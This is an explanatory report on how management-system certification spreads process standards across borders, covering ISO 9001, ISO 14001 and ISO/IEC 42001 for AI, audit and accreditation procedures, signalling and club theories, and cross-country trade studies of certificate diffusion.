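# Management-system certification as a way to spread process standards: from ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 to ISO/IEC 42001 for AI

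## What a management-system certificate is and how it crosses borders

A management-system standard is a published set of rules for how an organisation runs itself, covering who is responsible for what, how the organisation assesses risks, which records it keeps and how often its managers review the results. An organisation that follows such a standard can hire an outside firm to audit it and issue a certificate if it passes. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a Geneva body whose members are national standards institutes, publishes the best-known standards of this kind. Its quality standard, ISO 9001, had about 1.6 million valid certificates at the end of 2025, according to Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025*. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard of the same type for artificial intelligence, appeared in December 2023.

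The spread of such certificates across borders is somewhat puzzling. A buyer can inspect and test an imported product but cannot see the factory or laboratory behind it. Scholars of trade therefore expected rules about how firms make things to stay local, while rules about the products themselves spread. A certificate might get around this difficulty because someone who has been inside the factory vouches for it to someone who has not. Whether certificates spread, why they spread, and whether they change what firms do are separate questions, and a rising number of certificates is evidence only on the first.

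### Why rules about products travel more easily

A product standard is a rule about the properties of a finished product, such as the amount of lead in a paint. A process standard is a rule about how somebody makes or runs something, and nobody can check it by inspecting the finished product. Limits on a steelworks' chimney emissions are process standards. Management-system standards are also process standards, but they are one step further from the product because they cover how managers decide on, record and review what happens at the furnace, and affect the furnace itself only indirectly.

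The classic account of how product standards spread is the "California effect", which the political scientist David Vogel described in *Trading Up* (1995). As Vogel and Kagan explained in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (2002), it starts with a large, rich market that has strict rules. Foreign firms must meet those rules to sell there. Once they have paid for the change, they would rather make one version of a product than two, and they want their rivals at home to bear the same cost, so they press their own government to copy the strict rule. Canada, for instance, tightened its car emission standards in response to changes in California and in the United States as a whole. Vogel was arguing against the fear of a "race to the bottom", in which countries competing for investment keep loosening their rules. The effect is more likely when the strict market is much larger than the exporter's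 home market and when compliance costs little compared with the sales it protects.

Very little of this works for rules about how a product is made. Steel from a dirty mill is indistinguishable from steel made with the most expensive emission controls, as the political scientist Fritz Scharpf pointed out in 1995, so a foreign mill gains nothing by copying the stricter country's limits. Vogel and Kagan cite some evidence from the European Union, a 2000 study by Jonathan Golub, who found that Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark pulled the EU's product rules up towards their own level. Common rules on production, however, often settled at the lowest common denominator and did little more than restate what most member states already required.

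There are exceptions. The European Community used access to its fur market to push Canada, and to a lesser degree the United States, towards stricter rules on leg-hold traps, and a trapping rule is a process standard. But the Community had to be willing to close its market, and the change was fairly cheap for the exporting countries. A government can't apply this pressure where trade rules forbid it to exclude goods because of how they were produced.

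Vogel and Kagan reserve the term "California effect" for market forces, and they note that process standards can spread in other ways, including through international agreements and multinational companies that run all their plants the same way. Certification may be another way, and it does not need a government. Trade law restrains states, so a purchasing manager can generally drop a supplier for lacking a certificate without breaking a trade agreement.

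### Four standards with a common frame

Four standards matter most here. Suppliers use ISO 9001, a quality standard from 1987, to show that they can consistently deliver what their customers require. ISO 14001, from 1996, is for managing an organisation's effects on the environment. ISO/IEC 27001, from 2005, is for protecting information against theft, corruption and loss. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, is meant to help organisations develop, provide or use AI responsibly. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the last two jointly with ISO. ANSI, the American standards institute, reported that a new edition of ISO 14001 came out on 15 April 2026, and ISO (2026) launched a new edition of ISO 9001 on 16 September.

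All four rest on a cycle known as plan-do-check-act. A dye works that adopts ISO 14001, for example, first identifies which of its activities affect the environment, finds that its waste water does the most harm, and chooses its own target for reducing the dye in it (plan). It trains staff, writes operating procedures and runs the plant accordingly (do). It measures the waste water, has its own staff audit the procedures, and reports the results to senior managers (check). Where something has gone wrong, it looks for the cause, corrects it and adjusts the plan (act), and the cycle begins again.

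The standards also share a common layout, which ISO calls the harmonised structure. They have identical clause numbers, clause titles and core definitions, along with some of the same text, and each adds material specific to its field. Clauses 1 to 3 are preliminary, and clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements.

| Clause | Title | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Context of the organization | Identifies outside expectations and sets the scope of the system |
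| 5 | Leadership | Adopts a policy and assigns responsibilities |
| 6 | Planning | Assesses risks and sets objectives |
| 7 | Support | Provides money, competent staff and documents |
| 8 | Operation | Carries out the plans |
| 9 | Performance evaluation | Measures, audits itself and reviews the results |
| 10 | Improvement | Corrects failures and their causes |

Clause 6 is the "plan" of the cycle, clauses 7 and 8 the "do", clause 9 the "check" and clause 10 the "act", while clauses 4 and 5 provide the setting for the whole cycle. As a result, a second certificate takes less effort than the first. A company that already holds ISO/IEC 27001 has an internal audit programme, regular management reviews and document controls, all of which it can extend to cover AI. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, observes that security and compliance teams may adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as an extension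 of ISO/IEC 27001. ISO sells the two texts as a package at a 10 per cent discount.

### How an audit runs

A certification body is the firm that audits an organisation and issues the certificate. It follows a separate standard for its own work, ISO/IEC 17021-1. *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a set of slides from the International Accreditation Service (IAS) in the United States, sets out that standard's procedural rules clause by clause.

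Certification starts with the applicant proposing a scope, meaning the activities, products and sites that the certificate will cover. A conglomerate can propose just one factory, or a software company just one product line. Under the definitions in ISO/IEC 42001, which India adopted word for word in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), the "organization" then means only the part inside the scope, and "top management" means whoever directs that part. A buyer can therefore learn nothing about the rest of the company from a genuine certificate.

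The applicant also lists any outsourced work that affects the system and names any consultant who helped build it. The certification body decides whether to take the job and sets the length of the audit based on the organisation's size and complexity, the number of its sites and the risks of its activities. If many sites do the same work, the auditors may visit a sample of them.

The first audit has two stages. Stage 1 is largely a review of documents. The auditors read the policies and procedures, check whether the organisation is planning and carrying out its own internal audits and management reviews, and warn it of weaknesses that could count against it later. Stage 2, the main audit, takes place on site. The auditors interview staff, watch work in progress and go through records to check whether people do what the documents describe. They judge what they find against both the standard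 and the organisation's own procedures. They see only a sample and must include a disclaimer about this in their report. The two sides agree on the dates beforehand, and the client may object to a particular auditor.

A failure to meet a requirement is a nonconformity. The auditor must tie each one to a specific requirement and set out the evidence, but must not suggest the cause or the remedy. This is sensible, because an auditor who gave advice would have to audit it a year later. A major nonconformity casts doubt on whether the system can do its job, and the organisation must fix it before it gets a certificate. If the certification body cannot confirm the fix within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, an acceptable plan of correction is enough, so a newly certified organisation may well have known faults that it has not yet fixed. People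 who took no part in the audit then decide whether to certify.

The certificate normally lasts three years. The German certification body TÜV NORD CERT tells its clients that surveillance audits usually take place at least once each calendar year until the year of recertification, with the first within twelve months. According to IAS, these audits need not cover the whole system but always include internal audits, complaint handling and progress on earlier nonconformities. Before the three years are up, auditors review the whole system in a recertification audit, and a new cycle starts.

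Between these dates the certification body can audit at short notice, for example after a complaint. It must suspend the certificate of a client that stops meeting the requirements or refuses the regular audits. A suspension usually lasts no more than six months. If the client does not fix the problem, the certification body withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope to exclude the failing part of the business.

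### Who vouches for the auditor, and who pays

ISO writes the standards but does not certify organisations itself, and it does not let anyone use its logo in connection with certification. Organisations choose their own certification body, and ISO advises them to compare several. A distant buyer may therefore have no more reason to trust an unknown auditor than an unknown supplier.

Accreditation addresses that worry. An accreditation body, usually one per country, checks whether certification bodies are competent and impartial. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another, and those that pass sign an arrangement to recognise each other's work. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran the arrangement for management systems until the end of 2025. On 1 January 2026 a merged organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), replaced the IAF and introduced a single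 arrangement, according to *Using the IAF MLA Mark* by UKAS, the British accreditation body. Suppose a garment maker in Vietnam gets its certificate from a local firm accredited by the Vietnamese accreditation body. A retailer in Germany has heard of neither the firm nor the body, but it has a reason to accept the certificate because the Vietnamese and German accreditation bodies have both signed the arrangement.

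The chain is weaker because accreditation is voluntary. ISO's *How to become a certification body* explains that certification bodies decide whether to seek it, and ISO says elsewhere that a body without it is not necessarily disreputable. Ramaley, in *The ISO-Burg*, treats only accredited certificates as valid. The article, published by the IAF, says that the IAF's public database detects about 20,000 fake certificates a year. It also reports that two health ministries in the Middle East submitted all their certificates for medical-device makers during the COVID-19 pandemic and learned that only half were credible. Ramaley was arguing for compulsory use of the database, and two ministries in an emergency are not a representative sample of world trade. Still, the cases show that buyers can't safely rely on a certificate without looking it up.

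The organisation under audit buys the text of the standard (ISO charges 225 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 42001) and pays the certification body for the auditors' time. The certification body in turn pays fees to the accreditation body. The foreign buyer, whom the certificate is meant to benefit, typically pays nothing. Certification bodies therefore depend on fees from the firms they judge, and a firm that finds its auditor too strict can switch to another. Accreditation and the separation between auditors and decision-makers are safeguards against this, but the audited firm is still the certification body's customer.

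### A system of management, not a level of performance

The dye works set its own target, and a rival with the same certificate could set a much weaker one, because ISO 14001 contains no limit on emissions. IAF and ISO, the bodies behind the scheme, state in *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 14001* that the standard defines no specific criteria for environmental performance, that the audit is not a full check of legal compliance, and that a certificate does not necessarily mean the organisation can prevent accidents. The certificate supports the narrower claim that, within its scope, the organisation has a policy, knows which of its activities could do significant harm, sets objectives, monitors the operations that matter and corrects failures when it finds them.

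The certificate therefore shows a buyer abroad only part of the hidden process. The buyer learns that somebody manages the furnace in an orderly way, but not how much sulphur it emits. Similarly, ISO (2023) presents ISO/IEC 42001 as a way of managing AI risks across an organisation, not as an examination of particular AI applications, and a certificate under it does not show whether any given model is safe.

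That limit matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Frontier safety practices are their measures against severe risks from the most capable models. Developers run dangerous-capability tests, which check, for example, whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, defined in advance, at which they commit to stronger safeguards. They also protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run. Nearly all of this is process in the strict sense. A customer who sends questions to a model over the internet can judge the answers, but cannot tell from them which tests the developer ran before release or who inside the company can copy the weights.

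## Theories of why firms seek certification

Certification takes money and staff time, and is rarely required by law. Scholars have offered three main explanations of why firms seek it anyway. A firm may want to prove to buyers that it is well run, it may want to benefit from the good reputation that certified firms share, or it may be yielding to pressure from customers, governments and its own profession. All three can apply to the same firm, but they lead to different predictions about which firms get certified first and whether anything changes inside them afterwards.

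### Signalling: a cost that only good firms will bear

An employer can't see how productive an applicant will be, and every applicant has a reason to claim to be good. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence showed that a diploma can identify the more able applicants even if they learned nothing useful at college, provided that studying takes more effort for less able people. Able people get the diploma because the higher wage justifies the effort, while for the others it doesn't. Employers who pay graduates more then find that graduates are more productive, so they keep doing it. In 2006, Ann Terlaak and Andrew King applied this reasoning to ISO 9000, the family of standards that includes ISO 9001, treating the buyer as the employer and the certificate as the diploma.

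Let c_G be the cost of certification to a well-run firm, c_B the cost to a badly run firm, and p the premium, meaning everything a firm gains by holding the certificate, whether a better price or a contract it would otherwise lose. Only well-run firms certify when

c_G < p < c_B

The costs differ because a well-run dye works already keeps most of the records and trains its staff, while a badly run one has to start from nothing. Spence's example uses the same condition with different notation. Able workers produce 2 and less able workers produce 1, so the wage premium is 1. An amount of education y costs less able workers y and able workers y/2. If employers pay the higher wage to anyone with at least y*, the condition becomes y*/2 < 1 < y*, which holds for any y* between 1 and 2.

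A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the auditor. Suppose half of all suppliers are well run, and a well-run supplier is worth $60,000 more to a buyer than a badly run one over the three years of a certificate. Buyers compete for good suppliers, so they pay them the full expected difference.

| Audits | Cost to a well-run firm | Cost to a badly run firm | Premium | Who certifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
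| Strict | $40,000 | $90,000 | $60,000 | Well-run firms only |
| Lax | $40,000 | $50,000 | Falls to $50,000 | All well-run firms and a fifth of the badly run |
| Empty | $20,000 | $25,000 | $30,000 | Everyone |

Under strict audits, a well-run firm gains $20,000 by certifying and a badly run firm would lose $30,000. If auditors start to accept a manual written by a consultant without checking whether anyone on the shop floor follows it, the badly run firm's cost drops to $50,000, and it gains $10,000 by certifying at the old premium. Some badly run firms then certify, buyers get some bad deliveries from certified suppliers, and the premium falls until it reaches $50,000, where badly run firms no longer gain by certifying. At that point one in six certified firms is badly run, so the average certified firm is worth five-sixths of $60,000, or $50,000. The certificate is still evidence that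 a firm is well run, but weaker evidence than it was under strict audits.

If audits become a formality that costs any firm $20,000 to $25,000, every firm certifies. Half of certified firms are then badly run, the same share as among all suppliers, so buyers learn nothing from the certificate. Yet no firm drops it, because buyers would assume that a firm without one is badly run, and the firm would lose $30,000 to save at most $25,000. Spence found that an entry requirement in the job market can likewise persist even when everyone meets it and it conveys no information.

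In Spence's example, education signals productivity without raising it, and a certificate could likewise be an accurate signal without changing any firm. Raising the required level of education, y*, from 1.1 to 1.9 takes more effort but sorts workers no more accurately, so a more demanding requirement is not necessarily a better one. Spence also notes that the cost of a signal can depend on one ability and not another, so the same diploma may sort applicants for some jobs and be useless for others. Similarly, an audit that is easier for firms with orderly records sorts them by their record-keeping, not by how much they pollute.

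### Clubs: sharing a good name

In Spence's model each firm sends its own signal, but all firms certified to ISO 14001 carry the same label. A buyer who reads that one certified dye works has poisoned a river may think less of the others. The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash built their account on this shared reputation. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), they treat it as a club good, an idea they took from the economist James Buchanan. A club can deny such a good to outsiders, and one member can enjoy it without leaving less for the rest, as with an uncrowded golf course. A firm could clean up without certification, but it would get less credit because outsiders can't easily check its word.

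Members earn the good name mostly through the work of setting up the system and having an auditor check it. Potoski and Prakash cite an estimate that this costs $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility, and an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told them that large facilities spent about $1 million. Their evidence that the name is worth this much is stronger for regulators than for the public. All nine regulators they interviewed saw the certificate as a sign of some commitment. Only one of three plant managers thought it meant anything to consumers, although another flew an ISO 14001 flag outside the plant.

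Such a club attracts free riders. A firm that passes the audit and then ignores its own procedures enjoys the same label as a firm that follows them, and if enough members do this, the label loses its value for everyone. The club therefore needs demanding entry rules and a way to monitor members after they join. Prakash and Potoski, in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006), name outside audits, publication of the audit findings, and punishment of members who shirk. ISO 14001 has the audits but does not require firms to publish the findings. Its entry rules are also loose. A firm with a poor record of obeying the law can join if it sets up the system, whereas some American government programmes took only firms with superior records. In 2005 Potoski and Prakash saw no real mechanism for punishment. Certification bodies do have to suspend or withdraw the certificates of firms that shirk,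 but those firms are their paying customers.

Shirking is not always deliberate. In a later review, *Green Clubs*, Potoski and Prakash (2013) point out that small firms often join because a customer insists, and then lack the staff or knowledge to meet their commitments. Tougher sanctions would do little to help such firms comply.

A label gains value as more firms carry it, but a label that every firm carries no longer distinguishes any of them. Strict rules also discourage firms from joining, so a lax standard can achieve more in total if its members actually make the cuts it requires. In another invented example, a strict club of 100 firms that each cut 30 tonnes of pollution removes 3,000 tonnes, while a lax club of 5,000 firms that each cut 2 tonnes removes 10,000.

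Club theory and the simplest version of signalling theory differ on which firms should most want certification. In Spence's model, it is the best firms. Prakash and Potoski found that ISO 14001 appealed most to firms with middling environmental records. One plausible reason is that the leaders already have a good reputation, while for the worst firms the work would cost more than the reputation is worth. The two theories are compatible if buyers already know which firms are the leaders, because those firms then have nothing left to signal. Which firms join still matters for the effects of certification, because middling firms have room to improve and leaders may have very little.

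### Institutional pressure: coercion, imitation and norms

Sociologists are less inclined to assume that firms weigh up costs and premiums. DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, asked why organisations in an established field grow more alike even as their managers try to change them. Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* traces the paper partly to the sight of brightly dressed students running into the bathrooms before job interviews and coming out in muted business clothes, which presumably did not make them better at the job.

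DiMaggio and Powell described three pressures. Coercion comes from organisations that a firm depends on, such as a carmaker that buys most of its output or a state that requires a certificate from anyone bidding for public work. Imitation occurs when managers who are unsure what to do copy firms that seem more successful or respectable. Norms come from the professions. Quality managers, consultants and auditors take similar courses, belong to the same associations and carry a shared idea of how a company should be run as they move from firm to firm. DiMaggio and Powell expected these pressures to be strongest where organisations depend on a few sources of money or supplies, where goals are vague or the technology is poorly understood, and where managers share a professional training. The condition about poorly understood technology fits AI development in 2026 fairly well.

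Governments can also give firms reasons to join voluntary programmes without requiring them to. Firms sometimes join to persuade lawmakers that a new law is unnecessary, a motive that Potoski and Prakash (2013) call preemption. Regulators may also treat members more leniently. The same review cites a study of the EPA's 33/50 programme on toxic chemicals in which inspections of participants fell by 6.6 per cent while inspections of other firms rose by 8 per cent.

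A firm that seeks certification to look respectable has achieved its aim once it holds the certificate. Meyer and Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations which adopt formal structures to gain legitimacy tend to separate those structures from their daily work. In certification, this decoupling means that a firm holds a certificate while its daily practice departs from the documented procedures. A certified dye works, for example, may have a manual that satisfies the auditor but still run its vats as it did before.

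Boxenbaum notes in *Isomorphism diffusion and decoupling* that many researchers reversed this theory by treating the growing similarity of organisations ("isomorphism") as the cause of the spread of practices. The similarity is a possible result of that spread. Saying that firms certified because of isomorphism explains nothing unless someone can show who pressured, copied or taught whom.

A customer's demand for certification fits both signalling and coercion, so the two are hard to tell apart. Suppose a carmaker requires ISO 9001 in all its supply contracts. It may be using the certificate to choose among suppliers whose operations it cannot observe, or it may be powerful enough to impose its own practices. One way to find out is to look at suppliers the carmaker knows well. If its engineers visit a plant every week, a certificate would tell them little, so a carmaker that still requires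 one is probably not looking for information.

### When pressure from buyers should work

Buyer pressure means customers' demands, written or only expected, that a supplier hold a certificate. Together, the theories imply that buyer pressure requires four conditions.

Certification is useful to buyers only when they cannot easily check the quality they want for themselves. A buyer can measure the width of a bolt, so a certificate for it is unnecessary. Process standards meet the condition by definition, because they cover how a firm works, which a buyer cannot see by inspecting the product.

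A certificate matters more when the buyer is far away, because a nearby buyer can visit the plant, ask around and build up years of experience with the supplier. Potoski and Prakash (2013) argue that a label is most valuable to firms that can't convey the same information in another way, such as exporters in countries with a reputation for weak enforcement. Spence's paper suggests how such a reputation works. Employers judge applicants partly by traits they can't change, and treat each person as the average of those who look the same. If buyers judge suppliers by their home country in the same way, a supplier that can't easily move can still buy a certificate. Distance may matter less for services. Mangiarotti and Riillo (2013), in *A signalling framework for drivers of ISO 9000 certification*, found that in Luxembourg the certificate served as a signal of quality on foreign markets for manufacturers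 but not for service firms. Luxembourg is a small and unusual economy, but the result is a reason for caution in applying the argument about distance to companies that sell access to an AI model, which is a service.

The buyer must also be able to go elsewhere. The American car industry could require its direct suppliers, and their suppliers, to adopt ISO 14001, presumably because most parts makers need the carmakers more than the carmakers need any one of them. Sellers have less reason to comply with a buyer's demand when they have few rivals, and a customer who wants one of the most capable AI models has only a handful of developers to choose from.

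Finally, the buyer has to care about what the certificate covers. Buyers almost certainly care about quality, which ISO 9001 covers, because a manufacturer that receives faulty parts bears the loss itself. It is far from obvious that they also care about how much their suppliers pollute.

The pressure may also be a penalty without any reward. Potoski and Prakash (2013) suggest that investors in the chemical industry, for example, might punish a company for staying out of a programme that its rivals have joined, yet pay nothing extra to members. This does not change the signalling condition, since p counts losses avoided as well as money gained, but a study that tests only for higher prices could miss the pressure altogether.

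### When the harm falls on someone else

A dye works that pollutes a river mostly harms people downstream, not the buyer of the cloth. In the earlier example with strict audits, suppose the $60,000 difference between a well-run and a badly run supplier is now entirely pollution damage, and the buyer bears a tenth of it. The buyer will pay at most $6,000 extra for a certified supplier. Certification costs the well-run firm $40,000, so nobody certifies, even though society as a whole would gain from spending $40,000 to avoid $60,000 of damage.

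Conscientious buyers might pay more than their own share of the damage, but each has a reason to let others pay instead. Potoski and Prakash (2013) call this stakeholder free riding. They cite a survey in which 60 per cent of consumers claimed to have bought a product for its environmental qualities, but note that mass markets for green products had not developed in most categories. The exceptions they discuss benefit the buyer directly. People buy organic food partly for their own health, and appliances with the Energy Star label, an American mark for energy efficiency, lower the owner's electricity bill.

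Harm to outsiders can still affect the buyer indirectly. Campaigners may shame a retailer because its supplier polluted a river, or a regulator or an investor may start asking questions. The retailer then has its own reason to demand a certificate, but it needs protection from blame, which a lenient auditor's certificate may provide as well as a strict one's. The retailer also lacks the feedback that corrects employers' beliefs in Spence's model. An employer soon finds out whether a graduate can do the job, and a manufacturer finds out whether the parts fit. But a retailer may never learn what its supplier put into the river, so a mistaken belief in the certificate can last for years.

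The same reasoning applies to AI. A company that sends its files to a developer's model suffers if the developer leaks them, so it has reason to ask about information security. If a criminal used the model to help build a biological weapon, nearly all the victims would have no connection to either firm. Buyer pressure should therefore be much weaker for frontier safety practices than for data protection, unless law, insurance or public anger makes the customer bear some of the consequences.

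### Predictions to test

1. If firms use certificates as signals, well-run firms certify before badly run ones, and certified firms were already better before the first audit.
2. If the shared good name is the attraction, firms with middling records are the keenest, ahead of both the leaders and the worst.
3. If institutional pressure drives certification, firms that depend on a few large customers or on the state go first and their peers copy them, with little regard to how well any of them is run.
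4. Certificates concentrate among exporters with distant buyers, above all where those buyers' own countries already have many certificates and the exporter's country has a poor reputation.
5. As nearly all competitors in a market become certified, the premium shrinks and the certificate turns into an entry requirement.
6. Certification changes little inside firms that were already good or that only wanted to look respectable. It changes more where firms had room to improve and auditors check what people actually do.
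7. Buyers press harder for certificates that protect themselves than for certificates that protect third parties.

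## Cross-country studies of trade and certification

If distant buyers drive certification, countries that sell to markets with many certified firms should have more certificates than countries that sell elsewhere. Researchers can test this with an annual survey of ISO 9000 certificates by country, which the oil company Mobil began in the early 1990s and ISO later took over. Most of the studies use panel data, which follow many countries over several years, to find what predicts the number of certificates in each. The counts contain errors, but researchers have no better record for most countries.

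ISO 9000 certification spread unevenly across countries. *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices* (Guler, Guillén and Macpherson, 2002) reports that between September 1993 and December 1998, certificates rose from 35 to 8,245 in China and from 1,534 to 24,055 in Germany, but only from 0 to 20 in Nigeria. Britain had a head start because ISO had based the standard on a British one, and in 1993 Britain held 60 per cent of the world's certificates. ISO 14001 also spread unevenly. *An Institutional Perspective on the Diffusion of International Management System Standards* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2011) reports that by 2006 Western Europe had 44 per cent of certified sites and the Far East 41 per cent, while the United States had 4 per cent.

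### Why it matters who the customers are

The obvious measure of a country's dependence on foreign buyers is its openness, usually its exports as a share of GDP. Openness ignores who the buyers are, though, and a buyer in a country where hardly anyone has heard of ISO 14001 is unlikely to ask for it. The better studies therefore measure what may be called export exposure. For an exporting country i,

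exposure_i = Σ_j C_j × (X_ij / X_i)

where C_j is the number of certificates in market j, X_ij is what country i exports to that market, and X_i is its total exports. In words, take the number of certificates in each export market, multiply it by that market's share of the country's exports, and add up the results.

Two invented countries, Avonia and Brevia, each have a GDP of $40 billion and export $10 billion of goods a year, so each has an openness of 25 per cent. They sell to the same three markets in different proportions.

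| Market | Certificates there | Share of Avonia's exports | Share of Brevia's exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily certified | 20,000 | 70% | 10% |
| Middling | 2,000 | 20% | 20% |
| Barely certified | 100 | 10% | 70% |

Avonia's exposure is 0.7 × 20,000 + 0.2 × 2,000 + 0.1 × 100 = 14,410. Brevia's is 0.1 × 20,000 + 0.2 × 2,000 + 0.7 × 100 = 2,470, about a sixth as much.

Openness to trade could spread certificates, perhaps because exporters tend to be better organised, or it could start a race to the bottom in which countries cut corners. Either way, two equally open countries should have similar numbers of certificates. The one whose export customers hold more certificates should be ahead only if those customers' habits matter. A regression that includes both openness and customers' certification can separate the two effects. *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance*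 (Berliner and Prakash, 2013) reports one for ISO 14001, in which more open countries had more certificates, and so did countries whose customers had more.

The formula counts certificates without adjusting for market size, so a country that sells mainly to a very large economy scores high even if only a tiny fraction of that economy's firms are certified. The share of firms that hold a certificate would be a better measure, but nobody has that figure for enough countries. Berliner and Prakash partly addressed this problem by dividing certificates by GDP in an alternative version, and their main result for exports held.

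Guler and colleagues use a variant that counts imports as well as exports and squares each partner's share of trade, on the reasoning that a dominant partner has more than proportional influence. In the invented example, using exports alone, squaring gives Avonia a score of 9,881 and Brevia 329, a ratio of thirty to one. Squaring also lowers a country's score when its sales are spread over many markets. A country that sells everything to one market with 10,000 certificates scores 10,000, while one that divides its sales evenly among ten such markets scores only 1,000, even though its customers are just as accustomed to certificates. The squared measure therefore combines how common certificates are among a country's partners with how dependent the country is on a few of them. The choice seems to have made little difference, since the results were similar without squaring.

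### What the trade studies found

Guler and colleagues analysed ISO 9000 certification from 1993 to 1998 in 85 countries, which held 98 per cent of the world's certificates. They used a negative binomial regression, which suits counts that are near zero for many countries and in the tens of thousands for a few, and they measured each possible cause a year before the certificates. The coefficient on their trade measure was 0.722. Because they took logarithms, a country that was 10 per cent higher on this measure had roughly 7 per cent more certificates a year later, other things equal. Government spending was also positively linked to certification, with a coefficient of 0.463, which they interpreted as the effect of states requiring certificates from contractors. The number of technical articles on quality and production, their measure of professional knowledge, made no clear difference.

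They also measured imitation among competitors, by comparing two countries' imports and exports across 34 industries and weighting the similarity by the rival's number of certificates. Bangladesh and Vietnam, for example, might both sell clothes, even if to different customers. The coefficient was only 0.146, so 10 per cent more certificates among countries with similar trade were associated with about 1.4 per cent more at home. When they used an ordinary regression instead, the effect of trading partners remained statistically significant, but the effects of rivals and government spending did not.

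Neumayer and Perkins (2005), in *Uneven geographies of organizational practice*, measured trade more simply, by exports to the European Union, in a study of ISO 9000 certificates in 130 countries from 1995 to 2001. Countries that exported more to the EU had more certificates, as did countries with European colonial ties and better telecommunications. Certificates were also more common where manufacturing was a large part of the economy and more children attended secondary school, but also where productivity was low.

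The result on the EU is hard to interpret. The EU was the most certified market in the world, but it had also written ISO 9000 into its system for checking products before they went on sale, and some of its directives required a registered quality system. A Turkish manufacturer might have sought a certificate because a German purchasing manager asked for one or because European law required it. Export figures can't distinguish between these reasons, so they can't show whether buyers can spread a standard without help from governments.

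ISO 14001 is a better test in this respect because fewer laws refer to it. In *Racing to the Bottom?*, Prakash and Potoski (2006) studied 108 countries over seven years and found that trade encouraged certification if a country's major export markets had adopted the standard. This is Vogel's California effect applied to a process standard, which buyers enforce much as border inspectors enforce product standards. The finding also implies that trade does not encourage certification in a country whose customers are not certified.

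The strength of the effect changed over time. Delmas and Montes-Sancho studied ISO 14001 in 139 countries and split its history at the point when half of UN member states had at least one certificate.

| Coefficient on | 1996–2000 | 2001–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates in trading partners | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Certificates in countries that trade similar goods | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Certificates in neighbouring countries | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.07 |
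| Foreign investment | 0.28 | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Government commitment to the environment | 0.24 | 0.08 (not significant) |

The rows use different units, so figures can only be compared within a row. Direct trading partners lost influence while rivals and neighbours gained it. One plausible explanation is that a few demanding customers and keen governments start the spread of a standard, and firms then adopt it because all their competitors have it.

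Legal risk may have slowed early certification. In the early years, countries with more environmental law firms per head had fewer certificates, though the effect was small and later disappeared. An environmental audit produces a written record of a firm's violations, which a regulator or a plaintiff might use against it. Delmas and Montes-Sancho cite a survey of American firms certified before 1999 in which 62 per cent named uncertainty about how regulators would use audit information as an obstacle. This may help explain why the United States had so few certificates despite having so many firms in world trade.

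Berliner and Prakash then re-examined the trade effect with data on 129 countries from 1997 to 2009, and found that it did not hold everywhere. They expected certificates to matter most to exporters from countries where a factory can bribe its inspector, since foreign buyers assume that firms elsewhere obey environmental law. Using a World Bank index of corruption, which runs from about −2.5 (most corrupt) to 2.5, they found that export exposure did matter more in corrupt countries. The effect weakened as corruption fell and was no longer significant above a score of about 1, roughly the level of Slovenia or Uruguay in 2009.

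The effect is modest, however. In an otherwise average country with a score of −1, such as Nigeria or Paraguay, an increase in export exposure from one standard deviation below the mean to one above was associated with 3.27 more certificates. That is noticeable compared with the sample median of 18 certificates per country, but small compared with the mean of 735. Export exposure may well explain why Paraguay had a few more certificates than a similar country with other customers, but it is much less clear that it explains the tens of thousands in China.

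A less flattering explanation for the same pattern is that auditors in corrupt countries may sell certificates cheaply. Berliner and Prakash reply that corrupt countries would then have more certificates in general, when in fact they have fewer. But firms have reason to buy even a cheap certificate only if somebody wants to see it. If lax auditors are common in corrupt countries, certification should rise specifically in the corrupt countries whose foreign customers ask for certificates. The country figures can't show whether firms there were proving their good conduct or buying a formality.

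### Owners abroad

Foreign companies can also bring a standard with them when they build or buy a factory. This effect is measured in the same way as export exposure, but using each investing country's share of the foreign-owned capital in the host country. Prakash and Potoski (2007), in *Investing Up*, applied this measure to ISO 14001 in 98 countries, 74 of them developing, from 1996 to 2002. Foreign investment went with more certificates only when it came from countries with many certificates. The total amount of investment made no difference. They point out that investment can therefore preserve differences in certification between countries as well as reduce them, because a host whose investors come from countries with few certificates will tend to continue to have few itself.

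Later results are less consistent. Berliner and Prakash found that investors' home countries had no significant effect on average, but did have an effect in more corrupt countries. This effect was about half the size of the export effect and disappeared at a corruption score of about 0, near that of Brazil or Ghana. When they divided certificates by GDP, it was no longer significant once they also allowed the export effect to vary with corruption. Guler and colleagues found that the total amount of foreign investment did predict ISO 9000 certificates, with a coefficient of 0.369, and this result held under the change of method that eliminated the effect of rivals. Their measure did not distinguish investors by country, so it can't show whether the origin mattered.

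A foreign owner can inspect its own factory, so it doesn't need an outside auditor to tell it how the factory works. If it still requires a certificate, it may want to run all its plants the same way or have something to show campaigners and shareholders at home. Certification that follows foreign ownership is therefore weak evidence that certification works by informing buyers who can't inspect a factory themselves.

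### Where the studies disagree

Studies disagree most about ISO 14001. Albuquerque, Bronnenberg and Corbett (2007) used Bayesian methods to compare trade, geography, culture and other possible routes by which ISO 9000 and ISO 14000, the family that includes ISO 14001, spread across 56 countries over nine years. They found that ISO 9000 spread mainly through geography and trade, while ISO 14000 spread mainly through geography and cultural similarity. Delmas and Montiel (2008) also found no significant effect of trade on ISO 14001 in a study of only the chemical industry, covering 113 countries from 2000 to 2003.

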